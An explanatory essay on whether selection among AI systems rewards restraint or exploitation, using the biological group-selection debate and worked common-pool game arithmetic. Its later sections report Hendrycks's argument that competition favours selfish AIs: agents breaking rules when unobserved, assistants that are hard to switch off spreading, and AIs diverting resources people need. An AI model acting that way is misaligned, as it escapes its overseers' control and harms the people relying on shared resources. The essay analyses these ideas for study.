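# Does selection among competing AI systems favour restraint or runaway exploitation?

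## The question and a worked example of a shared resource

Natural selection makes some variants more common than others because of traits they pass on. Biologists have argued since the 1960s about whether, in a herd that shares a pasture, it favours animals that eat less than they could, so that the pasture lasts, or those that eat the most, so that the pasture is destroyed. The same question now arises for AI systems, which draw on shared resources and which people constantly select among, copying and keeping some and dropping others. This selection may reward systems that hold back or systems that take all they can get.

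Overuse of this kind has already happened on a small scale. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) mentions the automated crawlers that compete to download training data for large language models (LLMs, the kind of AI behind chatbots). Some of these crawlers unintentionally took down small code-hosting websites by sending them too many requests.

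### What selection needs

Selection needs variation, inheritance and unequal copying. The usual statement of these conditions comes from the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin. In his 1970 version, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* reproduces, individuals differ in form and behaviour, the different kinds survive and reproduce at different rates, and offspring resemble their parents in how well they survive and reproduce. His 1978 version changes the last condition slightly, so that offspring inherit the trait itself, whatever success it brings.

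None of those conditions requires genes, and Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, applies them to AI. Agents can differ in their goals, their planning and their picture of the world, and some will spread further than others. Hendrycks argues that inheritance does not require reproduction, only some resemblance between one version and the next. Even a model trained from scratch meets this condition, because developers reuse the designs, datasets and training environments that worked last time. A lineage is a system together with the versions that people copy or derive from it.

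Two of the problems philosophers have found with Lewontin's list matter for AI. The first is that counting offspring ignores speed. If two variants leave the same number of offspring but one does so in half the time, the faster one takes over. An AI system's fitness is therefore best understood as the rate at which it is copied or kept, whoever or whatever does the copying. The second, which Samir Okasha pointed out, is that a trait can be associated with both success and resemblance between parent and offspring without spreading, if the successful parents are the ones whose offspring do not resemble them. For example, a chatbot might win most of the market because it uses a shared service frugally, but if its developer then builds the successor using a different method, the frugality is not passed on.

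*Flawed in Nature, Perfect through Evolution* (2026) doubts that present AI meets the conditions. It grants that forms of selection are routine in AI, but argues that heritable variation does not arise naturally, because many models are monolithic and cannot generate variants of themselves. That seems right about a single trained model, but less convincing about the whole population of systems in use, where variation comes from rival developers, users who adapt a model to their own needs, and the many different instructions people give it. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, accordingly want risk assessments to cover the agentic system surrounding a model as well as the model itself. They also complain that regulators have no measurable threshold for deciding when such a system has become evolvable enough to worry about.

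### Four ways of choosing among AI systems

Selection differs from competition. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) points out that rivals can compete hard even when none of them can adapt, in which case nothing evolves. The paper also compares the training of a single model to the growth of a single organism. The analogue of evolution happens around training, when developers, consumers and regulators decide which models to use, copy or ban.

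Developers make the most visible choices, keeping some models and retiring others. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, does this routinely. Its *Model deprecations* describes a life cycle in which a model is first active, then "legacy" (no more updates), then deprecated (still working, but with a retirement date and a recommended replacement) and finally retired, after which requests to it fail. A developer may retire a model that users prefer. OpenAI set a retirement date for its popular GPT-5.6 in November 2026 although fans of the model considered its replacement inferior, as Blake reported in *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* (2026).

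Users also choose, by switching products or by imitating people who seem to be doing better. In the simulations of Willis and colleagues, users tell each other which model they run, what general attitude they asked it to take and how well it has performed, and the less successful tend to copy the more successful. Companies imitate too. Hendrycks gives the example of Microsoft, which moved on to Edge after users abandoned Internet Explorer. Edge runs on the same underlying technology as its rival Chrome, so Chrome's traits spread without biological reproduction. Hendrycks also warns that a product can spread merely by appearing useful.

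People can also copy and alter the prompts and agent set-ups around a model without touching the model itself. A prompt is the written instruction a model works from, and an agent set-up is the arrangement of prompts and tools that lets it act on its own. Hammond and colleagues expect such changes to alter behaviour faster than retraining does. A prompt that happens to make an assistant take more of a shared service could spread through an office in an afternoon.

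Finally, AI systems can help design their successors, by writing code for them or producing the data that trains them. Unlike in Darwinian evolution, improvements that a system acquires during its working life can then pass to the next generation. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) studies how this affects the speed of adaptation, and calls the mechanism Lamarckian, after the naturalist Lamarck, who believed that animals inherit traits their parents acquire. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* adds that such systems could improve by design, without waiting for a lucky mutation.

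### Many assistants on one service

Willis and colleagues give the example of many AI assistants, each working for a different user, that depend on one online service that limits the rate of requests it will handle. An assistant can send requests as fast as it can, which benefits its user, or it can send fewer. If too many send requests as fast as they can, the service slows down for everyone. The assistants do not know one another and have no way to agree on a norm. They also act too quickly and too often for users to approve each request, so in practice a user sets a general policy and the assistant carries it out.

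The service is a common-pool resource, meaning a stock that many can draw on and that overuse depletes. An assistant shows restraint when it takes less than it could, so that the resource lasts. An exploiter takes as much as it can. Both terms describe only behaviour, not motives or awareness.

A related problem arises when somebody has to produce the shared resource. Suppose some of the assistants store the answers they get from the service in a common archive, which saves everyone from asking again. The archive is a public good, meaning that it takes effort to produce and also benefits those who did not produce it. An assistant that reads the archive but never adds to it is a cheat. Willis and colleagues also have a game for this case. Each player either keeps one unit or contributes it, and the game doubles the contributions and divides the total equally among all players. If four players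 all contribute, each ends up with 2. If one of them keeps its unit, it ends up with 2.5 and the other three get 1.5 each. In a group of 64, a contributor gets back only about 0.03 units from its own contribution.

An exploiter takes too much from a common pool, while a cheat in a public-goods game gives too little. The public-goods game also starts afresh each round, whereas damage to a common pool carries over into the next, so the common-pool game is worth working through in detail.

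### The common-pool game, worked through

There are n players and a stock S, which begins at its capacity k, the most the resource can hold. In each round a restrained player takes S/(2n) and an exploiter takes S/n, exactly twice as much. If R is what remains afterwards, the stock then regrows to

R + 2R(1 − R/k),

though never above k. A stock of zero stays at zero. Willis and colleagues set k at four times n and run the game for 20 rounds. The figures below are this report's own arithmetic from those rules, and they assume players that never change their behaviour, whereas the strategies in the experiments could respond to what others did.

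Four players share a stock with a capacity of 16. If all four hold back, each takes 2 per round, the remaining 8 regrows to 16, and they can continue indefinitely. Each has 40 after 20 rounds. If all four exploit, each takes 4 in the first round and the stock is gone.

If one player exploits in every round while the other three hold back, it takes 4 in the first round and they take 2 each. That leaves 6, which regrows to 13.5. In the second round the exploiter takes about 3.4 and each of the others about 1.7. The stock shrinks again, but more slowly, and eventually settles at about 7.1, which gives the exploiter 1.78 a round and each of the others 0.89. Over 20 rounds the exploiter collects about 46 and each of the others about 23.

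Whether that counts as success depends on who the exploiter is compared with. It earns twice as much as each of its neighbours, whether after one round or a thousand. If users copied the four players in proportion to their earnings, exploiters would go from a quarter of the group to two fifths. Compared with a member of a fully restrained group, the exploiter is ahead by 46 to 40 after 20 rounds, but its lead has been shrinking since round 13, when its income first dropped below 2 a round. It falls behind at about round 50, and after 100 rounds it has about 189, while the member of the restrained group has 200.

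If a second player exploits the resource, the stock shrinks towards zero and all four players end up much worse off. Over 20 rounds, the two exploiters still collect about 12.5 each, twice as much as the two restrained players, who collect about 6.2 each.

In a group of 64, with a capacity of 256, a lone exploiter does so little damage that it hardly pays for any of it. The stock settles at 98 per cent of capacity. The exploiter earns about 3.9 a round, against the 2 it would earn if everybody held back, and no amount of waiting turns this into a loss. The change does not need anything like 64 players, either:

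| Players | Stock settles at (share of capacity) | Lone exploiter, per round | Each restrained neighbour, per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 44% | 1.78 | 0.89 |
| 5 | 62.5% | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 16 | 92% | 3.70 | 1.85 |
| 64 | 98% | 3.93 | 1.97 |

When every member of the group holds back, the payoff is 2 a round, whatever the group's size. Four is the largest group size at which a lone exploiter ends up worse off than if it had held back.

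In a large group, the stock is in danger when others start exploiting it too. If c is the share of players who hold back, each round multiplies a low stock by roughly 1.5c, so the stock dies out unless c is more than two thirds. Above two thirds, it settles at (3c − 2)/c² of capacity. In the group of 64, 21 exploiters leave about 3.5 per cent of capacity, while 22 cause the stock to die out.

A player that cared only about its own long-run income, and could work it out, would stop just short of this. The twentieth player to turn exploiter still gains a little by doing so, but the twenty-first loses. By then, exploiters earn about 0.53 a round and the rest about 0.26, where everyone used to earn 2. Players that copy their higher-earning neighbours don't stop at that point, because an exploiter on a collapsing stock still earns twice what its restrained neighbour earns. Each player that copies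 an exploiter helps to push the group into collapse.

Whether exploitation is the better strategy in this game therefore depends on the size of the group and on how and when the results are judged. In a group of four, a selector who compares whole groups and waits long enough would keep the restrained players and drop the exploiter, while one who looks at the results after 20 rounds would do the opposite. In larger groups, waiting does not help against a lone exploiter. Both points apply to how people choose among AI systems. Someone who copies a prompt after a good week is judging early. A developer who reviews a model after a year of use is more likely to see the damage, if it falls on the developer's own users and is not spread thinly across all developers' users.

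The pattern is more reliable than the exact numbers. The two-thirds line depends on the growth rate in the rules, and a resource that renewed itself faster would survive more exploiters. The rate-limited service is a loose fit for the game, because an overloaded server can recover within a minute. A forest fits better, as does a small website whose owner shuts it for good after too many crawlers visit. Still, group size had an effect in the same direction when Willis and colleagues had language models write the strategies for this game. Strategies written from selfish instructions won out in groups of 64 but not in groups of four.

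### Three outcomes and the main positions

Selection among systems that share a resource can end in three ways. Restraint may spread, and the resource lasts. Exploiters may spread and live on a depleted resource that still survives. The third outcome is collapse, in which the resource is lost and the population that lives on it dies out.

Hendrycks expects competition to favour selfish systems, as do the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels. In April 2026 the three warned that "evolvable AI" would sooner or later divert resources people need to live. A counterargument from biology is that selection can reward restraint when restrained individuals deal mostly with one another. This claim has roots in the 1960s dispute over group selection, which is selection through differences in success between whole groups. In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go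 Feral* (2026), the philosopher Maarten Boudry argues that everything depends on the selection pressures and on who controls reproduction. In his terms, AI is still domesticated rather than feral because it reproduces under human control. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry answer in *Reply to Boudry* (2026) that even breeding under human control can go wrong, because breeders judge a complex system by its behaviour and can miss a rare but catastrophic failure.

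## The dispute over group selection: Wynne-Edwards against Williams

V. C. Wynne-Edwards, a zoologist at the University of Aberdeen, made the fullest early case that selection can reward restraint. In *Animal Dispersion in Relation to Social Behaviour* (1962), he argued that animals keep their numbers below the level that would exhaust their food supply. He compared them with fishing fleets, which ruin a fishery unless the owners agree to limit the catch. Animals cannot make such agreements, so he thought they must have evolved a substitute.

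Wynne-Edwards argued that animals limit their breeding through social convention. In his view, they often compete for a limited number of tokens of food, such as territories or ranks in the group, rather than for the food itself, and an animal that fails to win one does not breed that year. He also thought that many gatherings, which he called epideictic displays, work as a census. For example, he thought that starlings wheeling over a roost at dusk can sense how crowded the area is, and that the flock breeds less in a crowded year. Nobody has shown unequivocally that such displays have this effect.

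An animal that limits its breeding leaves fewer offspring than a neighbour that does not, so Wynne-Edwards explained the habit by its effect on the survival of whole groups. In his argument, as *Levels of Selection* (Sinervo, 1997) describes it, groups whose members limit their breeding avoid stripping their resources and so are less likely to die out. The habit can spread despite reducing each individual's reproduction if it has a genetic basis and if groups differ enough in how fast they grow or go extinct.

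Much of Wynne-Edwards's evidence came from birds. On Scottish moors, red grouse cocks divide the ground into territories in autumn, and most that fail to get one die without breeding. Many seabirds lay a single egg and wait years before they breed. He interpreted both facts as ways of limiting reproduction.

The Oxford ornithologist David Lack had a rival explanation, that a bird lays the number of eggs that leaves it with the most surviving young. Suppose a pair that hatches four chicks can feed three to independence, while a pair that hatches six spreads the food so thinly that only two survive. Selection on individuals will then favour the smaller clutch, whether or not it conserves the flock's food supply. A seabird that flies a long way for each meal may be able to feed only one chick. A grouse without a territory may do better to wait for a vacancy than to fight a stronger cock. Lack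 thought that hunger, predators and disease limited numbers without any need for social customs.

Both men expected birds to lay fewer eggs than they physically could, so small clutches did not favour either theory. Adding chicks to nests was a better test, because a pair that is holding back for the sake of the group should raise more young when given an extra chick. In 1964 Christopher Perrins enlarged the broods of swifts to four, and these produced fewer survivors than ordinary broods, as Lack would have predicted. Later experiments on other species fit his account less well, since parents often managed to raise an extra chick. George Williams, an American biologist, had already offered a possible explanation, that pairs working harder one year are less likely to live to breed again. This is plausible, but it makes Lack's account harder to refute, because a proper test then has to follow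 the parents for life.

If Lack was right, a small clutch is not restraint in the sense used here, since the bird gives up nothing. Similarly, an AI assistant that sends few requests because the service penalises heavy users may not be showing restraint.

### Maynard Smith's haystacks

In 1964 the British biologist John Maynard Smith turned the argument into a model that others could check. In his model, mice live in haystacks. A single fertilised female founds a colony in each haystack, and her descendants breed there for several generations. At the end of the season the haystacks disappear, the mice scatter and mate, and the fertilised females found new colonies.

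The mice are either timid or aggressive, and a mouse is timid only if it has two copies of the timid gene. In a haystack that contains both versions of the gene, the aggressive version completely replaces the timid one before the season ends. A colony therefore stays timid only if both founding parents were timid. However, timid colonies send out more mice than aggressive ones.

Suppose that a share q of the scattering mice are timid and that they pair at random. Both partners are timid in q² of the pairs, so q² of the new haystacks stay timid. If a timid haystack sends out W mice for every one that leaves an aggressive haystack, the timid share at the end of the next season is

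q²W / (q²W + 1 − q²).

This is larger than q only if q is already above 1/(W − 1). If timid colonies are twice as productive, the threshold is 100 per cent, so timidity always declines. If they are three times as productive, timid mice must already make up more than half the population for timidity to spread. Even if they are eleven times as productive, timid mice must make up more than a tenth. A new mutation for timidity starts far below any of these thresholds and so declines, because a rare timid mouse nearly always pairs with an aggressive one.

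The result depends heavily on where the females mate. If a share s of them mate inside their own haystack before leaving, timid females mostly start timid colonies, and a rare timid gene spreads whenever sW is greater than 1. If timid colonies are twice as productive (W = 2), the gene spreads when slightly more than half the females mate at home.

Maynard Smith thought such conditions unlikely in nature. But he had also assumed the worst case for timidity, in which it vanishes from every mixed haystack. David Sloan Wilson, a prominent later defender of group selection, showed in 1987 that timidity does better if mixed colonies still contain some timid mice when they break up. How quickly timid mice are displaced within a group therefore matters as much as whether they are.

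### Williams's objections

Williams's *Adaptation and Natural Selection* (1966) did the most to turn biologists against Wynne-Edwards. Much of its force came from a rule that Goodnight (2005) quotes in *Multilevel selection*: a biologist should assume "the simplest form of natural selection" unless the evidence clearly shows that it does not suffice. For Williams, selection among individuals was simpler than selection among groups. If Lack could explain a clutch of four eggs without mentioning the flock, biologists should not invoke a benefit to the flock to explain it.

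Biologists can use this rule to choose which explanation to try first, but it is less useful as evidence about what happened. Goodnight points out that it allows group selection only where no lower-level explanation works, so biologists look for it only in altruistic traits, which harm the individual and benefit others. When individual and group selection favour the same trait, biologists following the rule attribute it entirely to individual selection.

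Williams and his allies also objected to the mechanism of group selection. Sinervo writes that any individual that breeds without limit can invade a group of self-limiting animals, and that individuals turn over much faster than groups. A selfish variant may take over a group in only a few generations, whereas the group may take many more to go extinct. According to lecture slides from the University of Utah, migration also makes groups more alike without making individuals more alike, so group selection has less variation to act on.

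The four-player common-pool game had the same timing problem, because exploitation took a long time to backfire. Selection among human groups can be even slower. Soltis, Boyd and Richerson estimated from records of group extinction in New Guinea that a single group-beneficial trait would need at least 500 to 1,000 years to spread through such extinctions. The gap between the spread of exploitation and its consequences may be just as wide among AI systems, since prompts spread quickly and a company may take years to fail.

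Williams distinguished a benefit to a group from an adaptation of the group. A herd of fast deer loses fewer members to predators than a herd of slow deer. But the deer are fast because slower deer were more likely to be eaten, and the herd's low death rate simply results from individual deer escaping. Williams called this a herd of fleet deer, as opposed to a fleet herd of deer. To show that a trait is a group adaptation, a biologist has to show that it spread because it benefited groups.

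Williams proposed using sex ratios to test for group selection. A few males can fertilise many females, so a group built for rapid growth should produce mostly daughters, whereas selection among individuals in a well-mixed population should produce equal numbers of each sex. Williams thought the known sex ratios were close to equal and counted this against group selection. The following year William Hamilton, another British biologist, published a list of insects and mites that produce a large excess of daughters. Many of these species breed in small, short-lived groups. Goodnight now considers group selection a stunning success at explaining biased sex ratios and a dismal failure at explaining the self-regulation of population size.

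Williams did accept one case of group selection. House mice carry a variant gene, the t-allele, which a male with one copy passes to 85–95 per cent of his sperm, instead of the usual half. A male with two copies is sterile. According to Sinervo, the geneticist Richard Lewontin calculated from these facts that the t-allele should reach a frequency of 0.70, but its frequency in wild populations was 0.36. The likely reason is that mice breed in small groups, often with only two males. If both are sterile, the group dies out and its copies of the t-allele are lost. Selection between groups therefore held back a selfish gene, though the groups were extremely small and the selection acted through their extinction.

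By the 1970s most evolutionary biologists sided with Williams. The evolutionary psychologist Tooby (2023), in *On The False Allure of Group Selection*, calls Williams's correction the most important advance in evolutionary biology since Darwin. Tooby is a partisan in the dispute, and later mathematical work was more favourable to Wynne-Edwards than Tooby acknowledges.

### Price's equation

George Price, an American working in London, published a general equation for selection in 1970 and extended it to groups in 1972. For groups of equal size it reads

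w̄ Δp = Cov(W, P) + E(W ΔP).

Here P is the share of restrained members in a group, W is the average number of copies its members leave, w̄ is the average of W over all groups, and Δp is the change in the overall share of restrained individuals. The covariance is positive if groups with a larger share of restrained members leave more copies per member. The last term averages the change in P within each group, giving more weight to groups with a higher W. This term is negative because exploiters leave more copies than restrained members of the same group.

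Two invented groups of ten are enough to show that the total can go either way:

| | Restrained : exploiters, before | Copies left by each restrained member | Copies left by each exploiter | Restrained : exploiters, after | Share restrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 8 : 2 | 3 | 4 | 24 : 8 | 80% → 75% |
| Group B | 2 : 8 | 1 | 2 | 2 : 16 | 20% → 11% |
| Both | 10 : 10 | | | 26 : 24 | 50% → 52% |

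Restraint becomes less common within both groups but more common overall, because the mostly restrained group grows much more than the other. In Price's terms, the between-group part adds 8.4 percentage points to the overall share of restraint and the within-group part subtracts 6.4.

The gain does not last if the two groups never mix. If each group's output continues to depend linearly on its make-up, the overall share of restrained individuals rises to 54.5 per cent in the second round, slips to 54.1 in the third and drops below 50 in the fourth. By then nearly everyone is descended from group A, and exploiters are taking over there too. Restraint keeps gaining only if something keeps re-creating groups that differ as sharply as A and B did.

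### Why large groups are a problem

Chance alone will create some differences between groups. Score each restrained individual as 1 and each exploiter as 0. If a share p of the population is restrained, the variance of a single score is p(1 − p). The restrained share of a group is the average of n such scores, and if the members come together at random, the variance of that average is

p(1 − p)/n.

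Only 1/n of all the variation then lies between groups. The rest lies inside them, where exploiters win.

Restraint gains overall when the fraction of the variance that lies between groups is greater than c/b, where c is the cost of restraint and b is its benefit. In the example, an exploiter always leaves one copy more than a restrained neighbour, so c is 1. Going from a group with no restrained members to one with only restrained members would raise everyone's output by 10/3 copies, so b is 10/3 and c/b is 0.30. Groups A and B differ enough that the fraction is 0.36, and restraint gains. In randomly formed groups of ten, the fraction would be only 0.10 and restraint would decline. It would spread only if random groups had three members or fewer.

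| Group size | Typical deviation from a 50% share | Variance that lies between groups | Benefit needed per unit of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25 points | 25% | more than 4 |
| 16 | 12.5 points | 6.3% | more than 16 |
| 64 | 6.3 points | 1.6% | more than 64 |

Random grouping helps restraint even less than the table suggests. A restrained member of a group of n receives about 1/n of the benefit it creates, so if the benefit is more than n times the cost, the member would gain from restraint anyway.

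The same problem arises in more realistic models. University of Maryland's *Group Selection*, a reading list with abstracts, includes a model in which successful groups send out more emigrants. In that model, only the size of the social group had any great effect, even when migration patterns, the number of groups and levels of kinship were varied. Altruism spread only if the ratio of benefit to cost exceeded a number of the same order as group size.

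### Hamilton's rule

Hamilton had reached a similar condition in 1964 by thinking about relatives. An act that costs the actor c and gives others b will spread if

rb > c,

where r is the relatedness between them. Full siblings have an r of one half and first cousins one eighth, which is why the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane joked that he would lay down his life for two brothers or eight cousins. A gene for helping kin can spread because the kin are likely to carry it as well.

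Restraint fits the rule because it is a form of altruism. Nahum, Harding and Kerr write in *Evolution of Restraint in a Structured Rock–Paper–Scissors Community* that restrained individuals give up resources to less restrained ones, and that this sacrifice helps their group last longer.

Goodnight argues that Hamilton's r is best understood as the proportion of the variance that lies among groups. On that reading, the condition worked out for groups A and B was already Hamilton's rule, with an r of 0.36. Calculating r from individuals instead of groups gives the same number. The average restrained individual in the example lives in a group that is 68 per cent restrained, and the average exploiter in one that is 32 per cent restrained, a difference of 0.36. Multiplied by the benefit of 10/3, this difference gives the restrained individual 1.2 copies. It gives up 1 copy through its restraint,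 so it ends up 0.2 copies ahead.

Most biologists therefore now see kin selection and group selection as two ways of calculating the same evolutionary change. The group selection method compares groups and then the individuals within them, while the kin selection method is based on who receives the benefits of an individual's behaviour. Given the same facts, the two methods agree on whether restraint spreads or declines. Hamilton reworked his rule with Price's equation in 1975 and stressed that r does not have to come from kinship. It can come from anything that brings similar individuals together, which biologists call assortment.

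The agreement has limits. Goodnight thinks that Hamilton's rule combines three processes that biologists should measure separately: selection on individuals, selection on groups, and inheritance. The dispute resumed in 2010, when Martin Nowak, Corina Tarnita and E. O. Wilson attacked kin-selection theory in *Nature* and 137 biologists signed a reply. Little of this affects the original question. The survival of groups can shape behaviour, as Wynne-Edwards argued, but Williams was right that nobody may assume it does. Whether restraint spreads depends on b, c and r, which Wynne-Edwards had not measured.

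Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson showed in 1990 that selection among groups can work even when groups are large and many individuals migrate. This requires that several different behaviours are each stable once they are common, so that newcomers take up the local behaviour and groups stay different. New groups must also draw most of their founders from a single surviving group. The result matters for behaviour that spreads by imitation and is an important exception to the rule about group size, but it does not apply to restraint in every commons. Restraint is not stable, even when everyone practises it, if a lone exploiter earns more than its neighbours and others copy it, as in the common-pool game.

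### Wade's beetles

This left open whether selection on groups could achieve much in living animals. Michael Wade, a biologist in Chicago, tested the question in the 1970s with the flour beetle *Tribolium castaneum*. He kept sets of 48 small colonies, started each colony with 16 adults, and counted the adults every 37 days. In one set he founded the next generation from the colonies with the most adults, and in another from those with the fewest. He divided the colony with the most (or fewest) adults into as many new groups of 16 as it would supply, then did the same with the next colony until he had 48 again. In a control set he did not choose among colonies, so only selection inside each colony could act.

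The groups responded within three or four generations, and the selected colonies at times differed from the controls by more than 200 per cent. The average size of the controls fell from over 200 adults to about 50 in nine rounds. Selection among individuals had thus shrunk the colonies without Wade's intervention, and his selection for large colonies worked against that decline.

Flour beetles eat the eggs and young of their own species, and this habit can be inherited. *Physiological Bases of Genetic Differences in Cannibalism Behavior* (Giray, Luyten and colleagues, 2001) describes strains of a related beetle that kept distinct high and low rates of cannibalism for more than two decades, although nobody was selecting for the difference. It also reports that cannibalism dramatically affects population size. When Wade looked for the causes of the differences between his own colonies, he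 found changes in cannibalism, fecundity, development time and body weight.

Other experimenters then selected groups of plants, rats and microbes, and William Muir selected whole cages of hens. Goodnight lists a dozen such studies and reports a significant response in every one, usually larger than the classical models would suggest. He gives two main reasons. First, Wade had founded each new colony from a single old one, so differences between colonies could build up over generations, whereas most early models mixed individuals from all the groups before forming new ones. Second, the models treated each gene's effect as independent of the other genes around it.

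Goodnight tested whether a species' response to selection depends on the species it lives with, using colonies that contained two species of flour beetle. He selected whole colonies for population size or for how readily the beetles emigrated, and both traits responded. The responses disappeared when he separated the species. When he paired a selected species with an unselected strain of the other, the response in emigration returned but the response in population size did not, which showed that the latter had depended on how the two selected strains affected each other. Selection on individuals can miss such effects or even move a trait in the wrong direction. According to *Experimental studies of group selection* (2000), choosing individual plants for large leaves produced plants with smaller leaves.

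Selecting among groups does not always improve the trait selected for. Dimond (2014), in *Three Perspectives on Multilevel Selection*, put parasitic wasps in vials, five females to a vial, and selected the vials that yielded the most offspring for a given amount of food. The average number of offspring did not rise, although the sex ratio changed. Dimond adds that under some definitions of a group, the experiment did not involve group selection.

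These experiments show that selection among groups can be powerful when an experimenter imposes it. They are weak evidence that it is powerful in nature, because the experimenter supplies the conditions that critics said were missing there: small groups, little mixing between them, and groups that are replaced as fast as individuals. That objection is weaker for AI systems, because people choose among them.

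### Yudkowsky's use of the experiment

The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky made Wade's beetles the climax of his essay "The Tragedy of Group Selectionism" (2007). He argues that the biologists of Wynne-Edwards's day began with a picture of nature they found beautiful, in which foxes limit their litters so that there will always be rabbits, and then looked for a mechanism to produce it. Wade supplied the mechanism by selecting for small populations. Yudkowsky writes that the adult beetles took to eating eggs and larvae, especially female larvae, instead of restraining their breeding. In his view, anyone who had calmly asked what such selection would favour should have thought of cannibalism long before voluntary birth control.

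His mathematical case holds up well. He cites a simulation in which altruism reduces fitness by 3 per cent, a purely altruistic group is twice as fit as a purely selfish one, and each group has 25 members. Altruists and selfish individuals end up coexisting. Selfishness wins if the groups have 50 members or the reduction is 6 per cent, and it wins or nearly wins if the benefit is half as large. These results match the rule for random groups, which is that altruism can gain when c/b is below 1/n. In the first case c/b is 0.03 and 1/n is 0.04. Each of the three changes makes c/b larger than 1/n.

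Yudkowsky's account of the beetles is less reliable. Wade found other changes besides cannibalism, including one in fecundity, which is at least a change in breeding. Yudkowsky also leaves out the colonies that Wade selected for large numbers, which stayed far bigger than the controls. Cannibalism was among the causes of the differences, so selection among groups had probably restrained this selfish behaviour in the large colonies.

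Wade also did not test what Wynne-Edwards had proposed. He rewarded colonies for having few adults and gave them fresh flour at regular intervals, whereas Wynne-Edwards's groups were supposed to succeed because their food lasted. In a comment on the essay, *Are we really still beating up on group selectionism here, Eliezer?*, a reader argues that the beetles vindicate group selection, since a population kept small by cannibalism would spare its prey just as well as one kept small by birth control. The point about the prey is fair, but it doesn't support Wynne-Edwards. He claimed that individuals give something up, whereas a beetle that eats its neighbour's eggs gets a meal and removes a competitor.

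Yudkowsky says that observation settled the matter for wild animals, because predators did not restrain their breeding and their populations often crash. He cites no study and admits he has forgotten which species the dispute was about. Biologists have since built models of "prudent" predators in which restraint evolves.

The essay's best-supported point is its warning about the choice of target. Selection for a low headcount favours anything that lowers the headcount, not only restraint. If a developer kept whichever team of AI assistants put the least load on a shared service, the selected assistants might make fewer requests, or they might block one another's requests.

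## The case that competition between AI systems rewards exploitation

Selection can produce exploitative AI systems even if nobody wants them. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argues that natural selection may largely determine which AI systems spread, and that it tends to produce selfish behaviour. If he is right, the most influential systems will probably be selfish even if many developers build altruistic ones, because others will build less altruistic systems that outcompete these.

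### Hendrycks's argument

Selection needs a varied population of AIs, and Hendrycks expects one. He thinks it unlikely that a single AI will go from incompetent to all-powerful overnight, before any others exist. Several models that pool their answers are usually more accurate than one, and armies, companies and private users want different things from their agents. They will also set different limits, and one company may tell its agent never to break the law while another tells its agent not to get caught.

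Competition between companies and between countries sets the criteria for selection. Hendrycks imagines a company whose AI has written good advertisements for a year from detailed instructions. The company finds it more efficient to ask for a whole campaign, and later gives the AI a bank account and the power to hire and fire. People check the work at first but stop when months pass without an error. A rival that keeps paying people to check has higher costs, and a country that keeps people in charge of its weapons may similarly fear falling behind.

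Hendrycks finds support in the history of AI. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, followed explicit rules that engineers could inspect. AlphaZero, which learned by playing against itself, could easily have beaten Deep Blue, but its decisions were much harder to explain. Large language models then acquired abilities that their developers had not planned and discovered only after release. This history shows that developers will give up systems they can inspect for ones that perform better, but not that the systems became more selfish.

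Hendrycks uses "selfish" to mean behaviour that spreads a system's own information, often at the expense of others, with or without intent. Lions that kill the cubs of rival males are selfish in this sense, because the mothers then mate sooner. An AI that takes over a job and leaves a person out of work is often selfish in this sense too. The definition is so broad that it arguably covers spreadsheets, which took over much of bookkeepers' work. Hendrycks expects some harmless traits, such as accuracy, to spread along with more worrying ones. For example, a company is more likely to drop an assistant it can replace in an afternoon than one its daily work depends on, so assistants that are hard to switch off will accumulate.

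His point about limits is harder to dismiss. An agent that can break a rule when nobody is looking can do everything a rule-bound agent can, and occasionally something more profitable, so it should do at least as well. The same reasoning applies to a cap on how much an agent takes from a shared resource. But this reasoning assumes that everyone else's behaviour stays the same. In the common-pool game, if all the players drop the cap, they destroy the stock. It also fails when others can see the limit and reward it, as when customers pay extra for an agent that cannot cheat them.

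### Why Hendrycks expects no kindness towards humans

Animals sometimes help one another at a cost to themselves, and Hendrycks considers whether the same mechanisms would make AI systems help people. Kin selection depends on relatedness, and people are more closely related to cows than to any AI. Under Hamilton's rule, kin selection favours helping when rb > c, where r is relatedness, b is the benefit to the recipient and c is the cost to the helper. If r is zero, the condition fails for every act that costs the AI something, however much it helps people. Hendrycks reverses the condition by saying that the ratio of cost to benefit must exceed relatedness, but correcting this error doesn't change his conclusion.

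Reciprocity lasts only while both sides have something to offer. An AI about as capable as a person might gain by trading favours with people, but a far more capable one would gain little. Hendrycks compares this to the way people rarely cooperate with ravens because they get so little in return. People now have plenty to offer AI systems, since they supply the electricity and decide which systems to copy, but his argument is about a future in which AI systems no longer depend on people for either.

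Group selection would protect people only if groups that included them outcompeted groups made up only of AIs. Hendrycks doubts they would once people add nothing to a group's performance. Selection between groups can also make rival groups more hostile to each other. Chimpanzees cooperate within their troop and attack other troops, and he thinks AIs would be more likely to treat other AIs as members of their group than to treat people that way.

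He does not rely on moral reasoning either. It would keep people safe only if there were moral truths that an AI could discover by reasoning, those truths were good for people, and the AI acted on them.

### Overuse is a separate claim

AIs that are selfish towards people won't necessarily overuse the resources they share with one another. Hendrycks himself expects kin selection to make AIs favour each other and thinks reciprocity could develop among them, and both would help them limit their use. Copies of one model could ration a region's electricity among themselves for centuries and leave none for the inhabitants. The assistants on the rate-limited service fail in the opposite way, since each does exactly what its user wants and together they bring the service down.

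Hendrycks's discussion of arms races is closer to the problem of shared resources. Animals devote a lot of resources to claws, shells and toxins that often leave neither side better off, and he thinks AIs could end up in similar permanent conflict. He also repeats Maynard Smith's warning that selfish individuals can invade a population of altruists. Applied to a commons, this is the objection Williams's side raised against Wynne-Edwards, and it does not settle how often restrained AIs would deal mainly with one another.

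He goes further with an idea he calls fitness convergence. If some AIs can edit their own values, those that care about anything besides spreading will lose to those that care only about spreading. Even this would not guarantee overuse, because an AI that cared only about spreading would still conserve a resource if the shortage would fall on its own copies.

### Evolvable AI

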